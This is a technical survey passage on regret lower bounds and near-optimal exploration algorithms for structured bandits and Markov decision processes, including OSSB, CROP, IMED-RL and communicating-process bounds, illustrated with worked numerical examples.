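Exploring only near the best arm stops being optimal once the class allows more than one peak. If the class in the five-arm example allows two, a confusing instance can have a higher mean at either end arm alone, and the constant returns to 10.19. The true instance still has only one peak, but the algorithm must also be consistent on instances with two.

The most confusing instance is harder to find when the true instance already has the maximum number of peaks. *Multimodal Bandits* (Réveillard and Combes, 2025) gives an example with five Gaussian arms of variance 1, means 1, 2, 4, 2 and 3, and at most two peaks allowed. The pull rates are fixed at 0.01, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 1. Raising the mean of the second, fourth or fifth arm alone to 4 produces evidence of 0.5. Raising the first arm to 4 produces only 0.045 because that arm has very few pulls, but it creates a third peak.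 The instance must therefore also flatten the peak at the fifth arm. Moving the fourth and fifth arms to a common mean of 2.8 does this with the least additional evidence, 0.1. The most confusing instance thus changes three arms, lowering one of them, and produces total evidence of 0.145.

The set of confusing instances is not convex, so they are hard to find by standard optimisation. Réveillard and Combes show that, for a line of 100 arms with up to five peaks, the set would have to be split into more than 100,000 convex pieces. They avoid this by proving that every peak of the most confusing instance, except the new best arm, is already a peak of the true instance. Their method restricts the means to a grid and uses dynamic programming. It is the first tractable way to solve the programme for this class when the graph is a tree.

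### A bad arm worth pulling

In a linear bandit, each arm is a known vector x, and its mean reward is the inner product of x with an unknown parameter vector θ. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, use a two-dimensional example to show how far the cheapest exploration can be from pulling arms that look nearly optimal. Let the noise be Gaussian with variance 1, let θ = (1, 0), and take three arms with ε = 0.01:

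- arm 1 is (1, 0), with mean 1
- arm 2 is (0, 1), with mean 0
- arm 3 is (1 − ε, 2ε), with mean 0.99

A confusing instance must keep arm 1's mean at 1, so its parameter has the form (1, b). Arm 2 then has mean b, and arm 3 has mean 0.99 + 0.02b. Arm 3 becomes better than arm 1 when b exceeds 0.5, whereas arm 2 needs b above 1. The most confusing instance is the limit b = 0.5, where arm 3 ties with arm 1. Arm 3's mean rises only from 0.99 to 1, while arm 2's rises from 0 to 0.5.

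| | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Evidence per pull | 0.125 | 0.00005 |
| Pulls needed if used alone | 8 ln T | 20,000 ln T |
| Gap | 1 | 0.01 |
| Regret if used alone | 8 ln T | 200 ln T |

One pull of arm 2 loses as much reward as 100 pulls of arm 3 but provides as much evidence as 2,500. The solution of the programme uses only arm 2, so the regret constant is 8. Without arm 2, the constant would rise to 200, so adding a clearly bad arm can make a problem much easier.

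Lattimore and Szepesvári also write the constraints in terms of estimation error. In the limit, the variance of each suboptimal arm's estimated mean, multiplied by ln T, must be at most half the arm's squared gap. Arm 2 meets its own condition after 2 ln T pulls. Its other 6 ln T pulls are needed only to make the estimate for arm 3 precise enough.

### Why optimism and Thompson sampling stop too early

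An arm's optimistic value is its highest mean under any parameter still consistent with the data, and an optimistic algorithm pulls the arm with the highest optimistic value. In the example, arm 1's optimistic value is at least 1 as long as the true parameter has not been rejected. After N pulls, arm 2's estimate is close to 0 with a standard error of about 1/√N. With the usual margin of √(2 ln T) standard errors, its optimistic value drops below 1 after about 2 ln T pulls, and the algorithm then stops pulling it.

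These pulls supply only a quarter of the evidence needed to rule out the confusing instance. To remain consistent, the algorithm must get the rest from arm 3, which takes about 15,000 ln T pulls. The total regret is then about 152 ln T, or 19 times the optimum. Nothing in arm 2's own rewards would lead the algorithm to pull it again. Combes and colleagues note more generally that an index computed only from an arm's own rewards cannot be optimal in structured problems.

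This calculation uses the narrowest plausible margin and ignores random error in the estimates. For a rigorous proof, Lattimore and Szepesvári change the third arm so that their argument also holds for wider margins. They assume that the algorithm's confidence sets lie within √(c ln T) standard errors of the estimate and contain the true parameter throughout the run with probability at least 1 − O(1/T). They then set the third arm to (1 − ε, 8cε) and keep the other two arms and θ the same.

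The closest rival now has b = 1/(8c). Each pull of arm 2 provides 1/(128c²) of evidence, so the optimal constant is 128c² once ε is small. But an optimistic algorithm pulls arm 2 at most about 4c ln T times, which provides at most about 1/(32c) of the required evidence. Nearly all the rest must come from arm 3, which adds regret of order (ln T)/ε. With c = 2 and ε = 0.0001, the optimal constant is 512 and the optimistic algorithm's is at least about 19,700. As ε shrinks, the optimistic algorithm's constant grows without limit while the optimal constant stays the same.

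The argument about Thompson sampling is less detailed but has the same basis. The algorithm pulls arm 2 only if that arm's sampled mean exceeds arm 1's. After N pulls of arm 2, the probability that it does is roughly e^(−N/2), which falls to 1/T at N = 2 ln T. By then arm 2 is almost certainly not the best arm, but pulling it still gives the most evidence per unit of regret.

### Solving the programme during the run

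An algorithm has to solve the programme with estimates, and these come from the same pulls that the solution is supposed to determine.

Lattimore and Szepesvári deal with this using a three-phase algorithm. It first pulls a small set of arms that spans the space, each about √(ln T) times. It then solves the programme with the estimated gaps and makes the pulls it prescribes. If the estimates later move too far, it discards all its data and runs UCB. They call the algorithm "extraordinarily naive", but it is asymptotically optimal for linear bandits.

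OSSB (Optimal Sampling for Structured Bandits), by Combes and colleagues, solves the programme again in every round using the current averages. If every arm has at least its prescribed number of pulls, slightly increased for safety, OSSB pulls the leader. Otherwise, if the least-pulled arm has had less than a small fixed fraction of the exploration rounds, OSSB pulls that arm to improve the estimates. If neither condition holds, it pulls the arm furthest behind its prescribed number.

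The theorem for OSSB covers any structure with Bernoulli or Gaussian observations, provided the best arm and the solution of the programme are unique. Uniqueness ensures that small errors in the averages cause only small errors in the rates. OSSB's regret constant is at most the optimum times a factor that approaches 1 as the two safety parameters approach 0. In a test on linear bandits with 81 arms in three dimensions, OSSB had lower average regret than Thompson sampling, the three-phase algorithm and an extension of UCB. Both safety parameters were 0 in this test, which removes the forced estimation that the proof uses.

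### The programme as a game

Solving the programme in every round can be slow. *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (Degenne, Shao and Koolen, 2020) replaces it with a two-player game. One player picks an arm, the other picks a confusing instance, and the first player receives the evidence per unit of regret, KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ)/Δₐ. The value of the game is 1 divided by the regret constant.

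In the linear example, the second player picks the instance with b = 0.5. Arm 2 then yields 0.125 and arm 3 yields 0.005, so the first player picks arm 2 and the value is 1/8. In the single-peak example, both players randomise. The second player raises the mean of the 0.5 arm about two thirds of the time and the mean of the 0.4 arm otherwise. The first player picks the same arms in the same proportions, which are the shares of regret each arm should cause.

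The algorithm first tests whether the data exclude every instance with a different best arm. If they do, it pulls the leader. Otherwise it plays one more round of the game, in which an online learning method chooses for one player and the other responds with its best move against the current estimates. The players' average choices approach the solution as exploration continues, so the algorithm never has to solve the whole programme. It still needs a routine that finds the closest rival for given pull rates, which is the difficult step in the example with several peaks.

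The proof also relies on two other features of the algorithm. First, the best arm has a gap of zero, which would make its payoff infinite, so the algorithm replaces very small gaps with a positive number that shrinks over time. Second, the algorithm uses optimistic estimates of the payoffs, because an arm with an underestimated payoff might otherwise never be pulled enough to correct the estimate. The failure described above comes from optimism about an arm's reward, not from optimism about how informative the arm is.

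Degenne and colleagues proved that their game-based algorithms are asymptotically optimal for a broad range of structures, and compared them with OSSB and UCB over 200 runs per problem. OSSB adapted to the structure in more of the problems than the game-based algorithms did, but its regret was high early on in several of them. In one problem where most arms shared the same mean, OSSB never started its exploration step and followed the leader throughout. The game-based algorithms were never much worse than UCB, but they often began to use the structure late, sometimes not before the run ended. Degenne and colleagues could not predict which problems would allow early adaptation.

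### CROP and the cost of choosing an exploration plan

Jun and Zhang, in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, criticise forced sampling of every arm, because it makes regret grow with the number of arms even when the structure makes most of them irrelevant. Their algorithm, CROP, works with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which specifies the mean of every arm. Their illustration has five arms and these hypotheses:

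| Hypothesis | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose first that only A, B and C are possible and that C is true. Early noise may make B fit the data best. The programme for B prescribes pulling arm 4, which separates B from A. But arm 4 has the same mean under B and C, so an algorithm that follows the best-fitting hypothesis can keep pulling it without getting any evidence for C over B.

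CROP instead follows the pessimistic hypothesis, the one with the lowest best mean among those that still fit the data. Here that is C, whose programme prescribes pulling arm 5. If C is true, these pulls exclude A and B. If B is true, they exclude C, and B becomes the pessimistic hypothesis. This works because a hypothesis's programme is designed to exclude rivals with higher best means.

Adding hypothesis D causes a different problem, because B and D have the same best arm with the same mean but require different exploration. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, pulling arm 4 separates B from A with the least regret, about 23.7 ln T. If D is true, pulling arm 5 separates it from A with regret of about 3.9 ln T. If D is true but the algorithm explores as if B were true, its regret is still logarithmic, but the constant is six times too high. Only pulling arm 5 distinguishes B from D, and if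 B is true, pulling it ln T times for this purpose would add avoidable regret of order ln T.

CROP settles the question with a less strict test. Following the wrong plan adds regret of order ln T rather than T, so the error probability only has to be about 1/ln T, which requires evidence of order ln ln T. Jun and Zhang prove that such a term is unavoidable in some classes. If an algorithm's regret on one instance is below T^u for some u < 1, then on another instance it must pull some arm at least on the order of ln ln T times, even though that arm's prescribed rate is zero. CROP's guarantee matches the optimal regret constant only up to a fixed numerical factor.

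The "cheating code" example shows how much structure can help. Suppose one of 1,024 arms has mean 1 and the rest have mean 1 − ε. Ten extra arms encode the best arm's number in binary, with mean 0 for a zero and 0.5 for a one. If rewards have variance 1, pulling each extra arm 8 ln T times rules out every wrong code, for a total regret of at most 80 ln T. For ε = 1/32, UCB that ignores the structure has a regret of about 65,000 ln T, because it tests all the other arms against the best one.

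At short horizons the comparison can reverse. Jun and Zhang consider an oracle that knows the true instance and follows the optimal rates from the start. In the three-arm linear example, this oracle pulls arm 2 for about the first 27 rounds and loses 1 each time. A learner that used only arms 1 and 3 would lose at most 0.01 per round, so its total loss would stay below 8 ln T until about round 7,100. For any fixed horizon, one can choose a third arm for which the oracle pulls arm 2 almost all the time, so following the optimal rates does not guarantee low regret in the worst case.

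### LinIMED and worst-case guarantees

LinIMED, from *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*, was designed to keep regret to at most order d√T · ln T on every d-dimensional linear bandit, even when the available arms change from round to round. It was not designed to match the regret constant of each instance.

For an arm other than the leader, let Δ̂ be the estimated gap and w² a squared confidence width for the arm's mean. The index is

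Δ̂²/w² + ln(1/w²),

and LinIMED pulls the arm with the lowest index. In IMED, 1/w² corresponds roughly to the number of pulls. Here, pulls of other arms also reduce w², because all arms share the same parameter. The three versions differ mainly in how strongly they favour the leader, and the proved bound of order d√T · ln T holds for the third, which computes gaps from optimistic values.

The logarithm helps with the three-arm example. Once arm 1's mean is known precisely, the squared width for arm 2 is 2,500 times that for arm 3. This lowers arm 2's index by ln 2,500 ≈ 7.8 relative to arm 3's, so the algorithm keeps pulling arm 2 longer than its low average alone would justify. LinIMED performs much better than optimistic algorithms on this type of instance, but this result is experimental. The LinIMED paper compares its index to information-directed sampling, which weighs squared expected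 regret against information gained. One version of that method is harder to compute but has both a worst-case guarantee and asymptotic optimality, so the two aims are compatible.

### When regret stays bounded

If no confusing instance exists, the programme has no constraints and its value is zero. The algorithm can then learn everything it needs by pulling the best arm. For example, suppose two arms have means θ and −θ for an unknown nonzero θ. Every pull of either arm gives information about θ, and no instance leaves the better arm's mean unchanged while making the other arm better.

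Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, describe a company that decides each week whether to buy advertising. Its profit without advertising is known and set to 0, and the mean effect of advertising is θ. If θ is positive, the best choice is to advertise, which gives more information about θ each week, so regret can stay bounded however long the company operates. If θ is negative, the best choice is not to advertise, which reveals nothing about θ. An instance with positive θ is then a confusing instance, so the company must keep testing advertising, and regret over T weeks grows like ln T.

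The UCB-S algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each arm's mean and considers all parameters that fit every interval. It pulls the arm with the highest mean under any of them. Its regret stays bounded if, for some margin, the best arm remains optimal under every parameter that changes its mean by less than that margin. UCB-S pulls suboptimal arms at most on the order of ln T times, so the best arm gets nearly all the pulls. After a finite time, the best arm's interval is narrower than the margin, and that arm is optimal under every remaining parameter. From then on, UCB-S pulls a suboptimal arm only when an interval fails to contain the true mean, and the expected total regret from these failures is finite.

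The margin makes this condition stricter than the absence of a confusing instance, because a sequence of rivals may come arbitrarily close to the best arm's mean even if none matches it exactly. Lattimore and Munos found examples of this kind in which their theorem for UCB-S does not apply but a specially designed algorithm still has bounded regret. They attribute the difficulty to excessive optimism, since a rival with a very high reward can remain plausible until the algorithm has pulled the other arm often enough.

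For Gaussian rewards in problems like the advertising one, Lattimore and Munos prove that an algorithm with bounded regret when advertising is profitable must have logarithmic regret when it is not. For finite lists of hypotheses, CROP adapts to both cases, with regret of order ln T when the true hypothesis has rivals and bounded regret when it has none. An algorithm that forces ever more pulls of every arm cannot keep its regret bounded, because the forced pulls of suboptimal arms alone make it grow without limit.

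## Extending the method to decision processes where every policy reaches every state

In a Markov decision process, an action affects the next state as well as the reward, so an action with a low immediate reward can still be the best choice. The bandit gap must therefore be replaced with a measure that includes an action's later effects. The lower bound is easiest to extend when the process is ergodic, meaning that every policy keeps visiting every state. Probabilists call this property irreducibility and reserve "ergodic" for a stronger one, but the learning literature commonly uses "ergodic" for the weaker property, as Maillard (2023) notes in *Optimal regret minimization strategies in Markov Decision Processes*.

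### Gain, bias and the Bellman gap

A policy's average reward per step is called its gain, g. In an ergodic process the gain is the same from every starting state, but the total reward is not. The policy's expected total reward is higher by b(s) − b(s′) when it starts in s instead of s′, where b(s) is the bias of state s. Only differences in bias matter, so one state's bias can be set to zero.

Let m(s,a) be the mean reward of action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) the probability that the next state is s′. The gain and bias of an optimal policy satisfy

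g + b(s) = maxₐ [ m(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) · b(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. The Bellman gap Δ(s,a) is the amount by which an action falls short of this maximum. It is the expected loss from taking action a once in state s and playing optimally from then on.

Consider a process with two states and known rewards, 0 in state A and 1 in state B. In A, the learner chooses between a fast action, which leads to B with probability 0.5, and a slow action, which leads to B with probability 0.3. Otherwise the learner stays in A. State B has a single action, which leads to A with probability 0.5.

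The optimal policy uses the fast action and spends half its time in B, so the gain is 0.5. Under this policy the next state is equally likely to be A or B, whatever the current state. Starting in B instead of A is therefore worth one extra reward, and the bias difference is 1. The slow action lowers the chance of reaching B by 0.2, so its gap is 0.2 · 1 = 0.2. A policy that always uses the slow action spends 62.5% of its time in A and has a gain of 0.375. Its loss per step is 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125, which equals the fraction of time in A times the gap, 0.625 · 0.2.

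The same accounting works for any algorithm. By the definition of the gap, the expected reward of a step is g + b(s) − Δ(s,a) minus the expected bias of the next state. Over T steps, nearly all the bias terms cancel, because the next state of one step is the current state of the following one. This leaves

R(T) = Σ Δ(s,a) · E[N(s,a)] + E[b(s at the end)] − b(s at the start),

where N(s,a) counts how often the algorithm has chosen a in s. The last two terms differ by at most the span of the bias, which is its largest value minus its smallest. The span is 1 in the example and does not grow with T. As in a bandit, a lower bound on the number of suboptimal choices therefore gives a lower bound on regret.

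### Why changing one pair is enough

In an ergodic process without further structure, the closest rival process changes only one state-action pair, although a rival could change rewards and transitions in many states at once.

Suppose a rival leaves every optimal pair of the true process unchanged but makes all the old optimal policies suboptimal. An old optimal policy has the same gain and bias in both processes, because it uses only unchanged pairs. If no pair in the rival beat the old value g + b(s), this policy would satisfy the optimality equation there and would still be optimal. So for at least one pair (s,a), the rival's reward and transition law must satisfy

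m′(s,a) + Σ p′(s′|s,a) · b(s′) > g + b(s).

We can now undo every other change. The inequality still holds, because b and g belong to the old optimal policy. Consider the policy that plays a in s and follows the old optimal policy elsewhere. Its gain exceeds g by the excess in the inequality times the fraction of time it spends in s. Ergodicity makes this fraction positive, so the new policy is better. Undoing the other changes can only bring the rival closer to the true process. *Exploration in Structured Reinforcement Learning* (Ok, Proutiere and Tranos, 2018) proves this reduction for processes with unknown rewards and transitions.

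In the example, a rival might raise the slow action's chance of reaching B to 0.6. The excess is then 0.1. A policy that uses this action spends 45% of its time in A and has a gain of 0.545.

Policy iteration, a standard method for solving a known process, relies on the same property, that any suboptimal policy can be improved by changing its action in a single state. Pesquerel (2023), in *Information per unit of interaction in stochastic sequential decision making*, stresses how much this shrinks the search. With S states and A actions in each, there are A^S deterministic policies, but fewer than S·A of them differ from a given policy in exactly one state.

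The main advantage of arguing pair by pair, rather than policy by policy as Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam did in 1988, is that it requires far fewer comparisons. With ten states and four actions in each, it requires only 30, one for each of the three alternative actions in each state, instead of more than a million. It also uses the data better, because each observation of a state-action pair is informative about every policy that uses the pair, which here is a quarter of all policies.

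### The lower bound

The confusion cost of a suboptimal pair is the smallest change to its reward law r and transition law p that makes the action optimal:

K(s,a) = inf { KL(r, r′) + KL(p, p′) : m′ + Σ p′(s′) · b(s′) > g + b(s) }.

The two divergences add up because the reward and the next state are independent once the learner has chosen the pair.

One step of the bandit proof needs a new argument, because the algorithm does not fully control how often it is in state s. Ok and colleagues use ergodicity again. Whatever the algorithm does, the probability that it spends less than some fixed fraction of the T steps in s falls exponentially with T. On the true process, a consistent algorithm therefore almost always visits s in at least that fraction of the steps, and chooses suboptimal actions there at most √T times. On the rival, where a has become the only optimal action in s, the probability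 of the same behaviour is at most about T^(α−1) for any α > 0. As before, the data must supply about ln T of evidence, and only choices of a in s provide any. Hence

lim inf E[N(s,a)] / ln T ≥ 1 / K(s,a), and lim inf R(T) / ln T ≥ Σ Δ(s,a) / K(s,a),

where the sum runs over suboptimal pairs.

This bound comes from Burnetas and Katehakis (1997). Ok and colleagues say that the original result assumes known rewards and that their own version removes this assumption. Pesquerel and Maillard state the bound for unknown rewards in *IMED-RL* (2022) and credit it to the 1997 paper.

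In the two-state example, the slow action's chance of reaching B must be above 0.5 in the rival model. The KL divergence is kl(0.3, 0.5) ≈ 0.0823, so the regret constant is 0.2/0.0823 ≈ 2.43. At T = 10,000, the leading terms are about 112 slow choices and a regret of about 22.

The result is the same if the designer knows only that the slow action's reward lies between 0 and 1. A rival could then also have a higher reward, but raising the mean reward by a small amount δ adds at least δ to the divergence. The last δ of the change in transition probability adds only about 0.8δ, so the closest rival still differs only in the transition.

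How often the learner visits a state affects the regret bound only through the gap. Suppose B leads back to A with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. The optimal policy is then in A only one sixth of the time, but the learner must still choose the slow action about 112 times, because the KL divergence between that action's transitions and those in the most confusing instance has not changed. The action's gap rises to 0.33, since reaching B is now worth 1.67, and the regret constant rises to 4.05.

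Some state-action pairs have an infinite confusion cost and add nothing to the bound. In Balsubramani's example from a four-state machine-maintenance problem, replacing a deteriorated machine already leads to the state with the largest bias, so no change to the transition law could make replacement optimal in a state where it isn't already.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Ok and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to bound the regret constant from above. If H is the span of the bias and δ the smallest positive gap, the constant is at most 2(H+1)²/δ times the number of state-action pairs. This upper bound shows how the constant can grow with the size of the process, but it may be very loose. In the example, it gives 40 for the single suboptimal pair, about sixteen times the true constant.

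### When states and actions share structure

The survey *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) describes growth with the number of states and actions as the major drawback of tabular bounds. Structure can reduce this growth. Ok and colleagues extend the Graves–Lai programme for structured bandits to ergodic decision processes. State-action pairs replace arms, Bellman gaps replace bandit gaps, and each divergence covers both the reward and the next state. Without structure, the programme splits into the separate bounds above.

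The main example is a Lipschitz class, in which nearby state-action pairs have similar rewards and transitions. A rival that makes one pair optimal must therefore change nearby pairs too. This lets an algorithm explore a set of representative pairs, spaced so that every suboptimal pair has a representative close by. A rival that makes a suboptimal pair optimal changes that pair's representative by at least half the smallest change that could make any such pair optimal. About 8((H+1)/δ)² · ln T observations of each representative are enough to detect this.

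If H and δ stay fixed, the number of representatives depends on the size and smoothness of the space, not on its number of states. The resulting upper bound on the regret constant is 8(H+1)³/δ² per representative, compared with 2(H+1)²/δ per pair without structure. For H = 1 and δ = 0.2, the Lipschitz bound is smaller only if there are more than 40 pairs per representative. This comparison concerns only the explicit formulas, since the true structured constant is never larger than the unstructured one.

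Ok and colleagues also propose an algorithm, DEL (Directed Exploration Learning), which re-solves the programme with current estimates, as OSSB does for structured bandits. DEL also uses a rule based on the 1997 algorithm of Burnetas and Katehakis to keep the apparently best action well sampled. For Bernoulli rewards, DEL's regret constant is at most 1 + γ times the optimum, for any positive γ the designer chooses. This guarantee also requires the programme's solution to be unique and to change continuously with the process.

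The experiment compared two simplified versions of DEL, one that used the Lipschitz structure and one that didn't, on a process with two clusters of states. The learner could stay in its cluster or try to move to the other, which succeeded 90% of the time, and it earned a reward of 1 for choosing to move from the first cluster. After 50,000 steps, averaged over 48 runs, the regret of the version that used the structure barely increased with the number of states. The other version had much higher regret, and the gap widened as the number of states grew. Both versions used the looser explicit constraints, so the results show that using the structure helps but not whether DEL attains the bound.

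### IMED-RL, step by step

For unstructured processes, the pair-by-pair bound suggests running a separate bandit algorithm in each state. But an action's value depends on the bias, which depends on what the learner does in every other state. Pesquerel and Maillard's algorithm IMED-RL estimates the bias from well-sampled pairs and applies the IMED rule for bandits in the current state. With a single state, it is identical to IMED.

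At each step, in the current state s, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates its estimates of the rewards and transition probabilities. A pair without data starts with a uniform transition law, which keeps the estimated process ergodic.
2. It builds a "skeleton" of well-sampled pairs. In each state, an action belongs to the skeleton if its count is at least (ln n)², where n is the count of the most frequently chosen action there.
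3. It finds the best policy that uses only skeleton actions in the estimated process, and computes that policy's bias b̂. Value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly applies the optimality equation, does this.
4. It computes the estimated reward plus expected next-state bias of every action in s, including those outside the skeleton. The highest of these values is the threshold.
5. It computes K̂(s,a), the smallest change to the action's estimated laws that would lift its value above the threshold, and the index N(s,a) · K̂(s,a) + ln N(s,a).
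6. It plays the action with the lowest index.

Suppose that in the two-state example the algorithm has chosen the fast action 400 times and the slow action 30 times, and that its estimates are exact. An action in A needs at least 36 observations to be in the skeleton, so only the fast action qualifies. The fast action's index is 400 · 0 + ln 400 ≈ 5.99. The slow action's index is smaller, at 30 · 0.0823 + ln 30 ≈ 5.87, so IMED-RL plays the slow action. If the estimates stayed the same, it would switch back to the fast action once the slow one reached 32 observations. Leaving an action out of the skeleton keeps its unreliable estimates out of the bias calculation, but the algorithm can still play it.

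In a given state, IMED plays a clearly suboptimal action only about ln n times, which eventually falls below the threshold (ln n)², so the action drops out of the skeleton. If the best skeleton policy is suboptimal, ergodicity guarantees that some state has an action that improves the policy, and that the learner will keep returning to this state. IMED then plays the improving action in most visits, so its count soon passes (ln n)² and the action joins the skeleton. The algorithm thus carries out a version of policy iteration while it learns.

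Burnetas and Katehakis used a similar skeleton in 1997, but their threshold was (ln N)², with N the total number of visits to the state. Pesquerel shows that this can leave no action in the skeleton. With four actions, the first three visits each use a new action, so no action has more than one observation and none reaches the threshold of (ln 3)² ≈ 1.2. A new observation can also empty the skeleton. If two actions have counts of 3 and 2, the first qualifies. After one more observation of the second, both counts are 3, but the threshold rises to 3.2 and both fail. With 100 actions, the skeleton in a state can be empty from its third visit to its hundredth. Replacing N with the largest action count, n, solves the problem because n is always greater than (ln n)².

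### Computing the index

The confusion cost has almost the same formula as for bounded rewards in a bandit. Pesquerel and Maillard replace the reward by R + b(S′), the reward plus the bias of the next state S′:

K(s,a) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1/(M−x) of E[ln(1 − λ(R + b(S′) − x))].

Here x is the threshold, and M is the highest possible reward plus the highest bias. Moving to the state with the highest bias therefore plays the role of a top reward. A confusing instance can give an action a small probability of moving there, even if the action has never led to it. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, confusing instances cannot include any others, and both the lower bound and the index change.

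The formula is not always exact for the cost defined above, because it allows the rival's reward and next state to depend on each other. If the slow action's reward can be as high as 1, the formula gives 0.0797 instead of 0.0823. The corresponding rival occasionally gives a reward of 1 and moves to B at the same time. An index based on this value would require about 3% more slow choices than the lower bound for independent rewards and transitions.

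### What the theorem guarantees

Pesquerel and Maillard prove that IMED-RL attains the lower bound in every ergodic process whose rewards have light tails, a known upper limit and means below that limit. For every small enough ε > 0, its regret satisfies

R(T) ≤ Σ Δ(s,a) / (K(s,a) − εΓ(s)) · ln T + a constant that depends on ε,

where Γ(s) depends only on the process and the state. Letting T grow and then ε shrink gives the regret constant.

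The proof divides the steps into two groups. The first group consists of steps where the skeleton contains no optimal policy or its bias is off by more than ε. The expected number of these steps stays bounded. In the remaining steps, the choice of action in each state is nearly the correct bandit problem, and the analysis of IMED applies.

The constant comes from sums of convergent series, and Pesquerel and Maillard give no practical value for it. They also show that the regret exceeds the leading term by at most the order of (ln T)^(10/11). At T = 10,000, ln T is 9.2 and (ln T)^(10/11) is 7.5, so the theorem allows a large excess at ordinary horizons. Its leading constant is still much smaller than the one in the logarithmic guarantee for UCRL2, an earlier optimistic algorithm. UCRL2's constant is 34D²S²A/Δ, where the diameter D is the longest expected travel time between two states under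 the best policy for the trip. In the two-state example, this exceeds 5,000, compared with 2.43 for Pesquerel and Maillard's theorem.

### The original experiments

Pesquerel and Maillard compared IMED-RL with UCRL3, PSRL and Q-learning. UCRL3 is a more recent optimistic method from the same family as UCRL2. PSRL extends Thompson sampling by drawing a whole decision process from the posterior and following its best policy. Q-learning estimates the values of actions without a model of the transitions. Pesquerel's thesis reports more experiments, most of them 10,000 steps long, with results averaged over 256 runs.

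The first environment, RiverSwim, is a chain of states with a reward of 0.05 at the left end and almost 1 at the right end. Moving left always succeeds, while moving right from a middle state succeeds 35% of the time. IMED-RL had the lowest regret with 6 states. With 25 states, PSRL had trouble finding the distant reward, and IMED-RL clearly outperformed the others by the end.

IMED-RL also did best in two grid worlds with a single rewarding state, one with four rooms and 20 states and the other with two rooms and 55 states. In the larger one, it was the only algorithm whose regret began to level off within 10,000 steps. But in a random decision process with ten states, where about 80% of the state-action pairs gave rewards of at least 0.4, PSRL and Q-learning had lower regret than IMED-RL. Both start with optimistic or prior values that suit plentiful rewards.

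The thesis also gives average running times in seconds per run:

| Environment | IMED-RL | PSRL | UCRL3 | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 25 states | 5.56 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| RiverSwim, 25 states, ergodic version | 1.45 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 8 × 8 grid | 1.82 | 0.75 | 6.36 | 0.03 |

IMED-RL runs value iteration at every step, which takes on the order of S²A operations. UCRL3 updates its policy less often but solves a harder problem each time, so which of the two is faster depends on the environment. Pesquerel suggests recomputing the bias only when the estimates have changed noticeably, although the proof would then need adapting. When Pesquerel replaced IMED with other bandit rules, the randomised rule MED performed about as well and UCB had higher regret.

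These results provide little evidence about the theorem. Standard RiverSwim is not ergodic, because a policy that always moves left never reaches the right end. For the ergodic version, the experimenters replaced the chosen action with a random one in 0.1% of steps. Even with 6 states, a learner that always tries to move left would then reach the right end less than once in 10¹⁵ steps. The theorem applies to this version, but 10,000 steps are far too few for regular visits to every state. The experiments also rank the algorithms without measuring how close they come to the lower bound. Balsubramani measured this in 2026 for machine maintenance and engine replacement.

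Pesquerel also built a non-ergodic environment designed to make IMED-RL fail. Two loops, with rewards of 0.99 and 0.94, lie at opposite ends of a chain with lower rewards. A learner must cross the chain each time its estimate of which loop is better changes. The index considers changes to only one state-action pair, but a policy that moves to the other loop uses many pairs that the current policy never visits. IMED-RL's regret varied more between runs than in the other environments, and PSRL did slightly better, but IMED-RL still learned the task.

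## Deriving the bound when good play leaves some states unvisited

In many decision processes, a good policy eventually stays in some of the states and never returns to the others. For example, a delivery robot that has found the fastest route has no reason to keep entering the side streets. Such a process is not ergodic, so the pair-by-pair bound of the previous section may not hold. The process may still be communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second.

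Boone and Maillard derived the regret bound for communicating processes. In their two-loop example from the background section, each loop has five states, and the average reward is 2 on the inner loop and 1 on the outer loop. Transitions also connect the two loops, and all transitions are deterministic. Every reward is Gaussian with variance 1.

### A rival that changes a whole loop

Suppose the designer knows the transitions but not the mean rewards. Changing a single state-action pair is enough in an ergodic process, but it fails here. If the learner takes one improved step on the outer loop and otherwise plays as before, it returns to the inner loop and never collects the improved reward again. The learner benefits only by staying on the outer loop, so that loop's average reward must be above 2 in the rival instance.

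The five mean rewards on the outer loop must then rise by a total of 5. Raising one of them by 5 gives 5²/2 = 12.5 of evidence against the rival per lap, while raising each by 1 gives only 5 · 1²/2 = 2.5. The most confusing instance that favours the outer loop therefore changes all five pairs. It is again a limit, because the loop's average reward must exceed 2.

To collect evidence of ln T, the learner needs 0.4 ln T laps. Each lap loses 5 compared with staying on the inner loop, so these laps cost 2 ln T. A calculation that allowed rivals to change only one pair would give 0.4 ln T, a fifth of the correct value. (Both figures leave aside rivals that raise the rewards on the connecting arrows.)

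The trips to the outer loop and back also lose reward, but they don't add to the leading term. The learner can make more laps per trip as the horizon grows, so the number of trips can grow more slowly than ln T. But at T = 10,000, the leading term amounts to fewer than four laps, so the reward lost on even one trip is noticeable.

### The bound

Let η(s,a) be the expected number of times the learner plays action a in state s, divided by ln T. Boone and Maillard prove that the regret of every consistent algorithm, divided by ln T, is in the limit at least the value of this problem:

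minimise Σ η(s,a) · Δ(s,a) over all rates η ≥ 0, subject to

- evidence: Σ η(s,a) · [KL(r, r′) + KL(p, p′)] ≥ 1 for every confusing instance,
- flow: Σₐ η(s,a) = Σ η(s′,a′) · p(s|s′,a′) for every state s.

Δ is the Bellman gap, r and p are the true reward and transition laws of the pair, and r′ and p′ are those of the confusing instance. The sum on the right of the flow constraint runs over all pairs (s′,a′). The constraint requires the learner to enter each state as often as it leaves it. Without this constraint, the problem would be the Graves–Lai programme for structured bandits, with state-action pairs as arms.

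As before, a confusing instance agrees with the true process on every optimal state-action pair (one that some optimal policy keeps visiting), but the two share no optimal policy.

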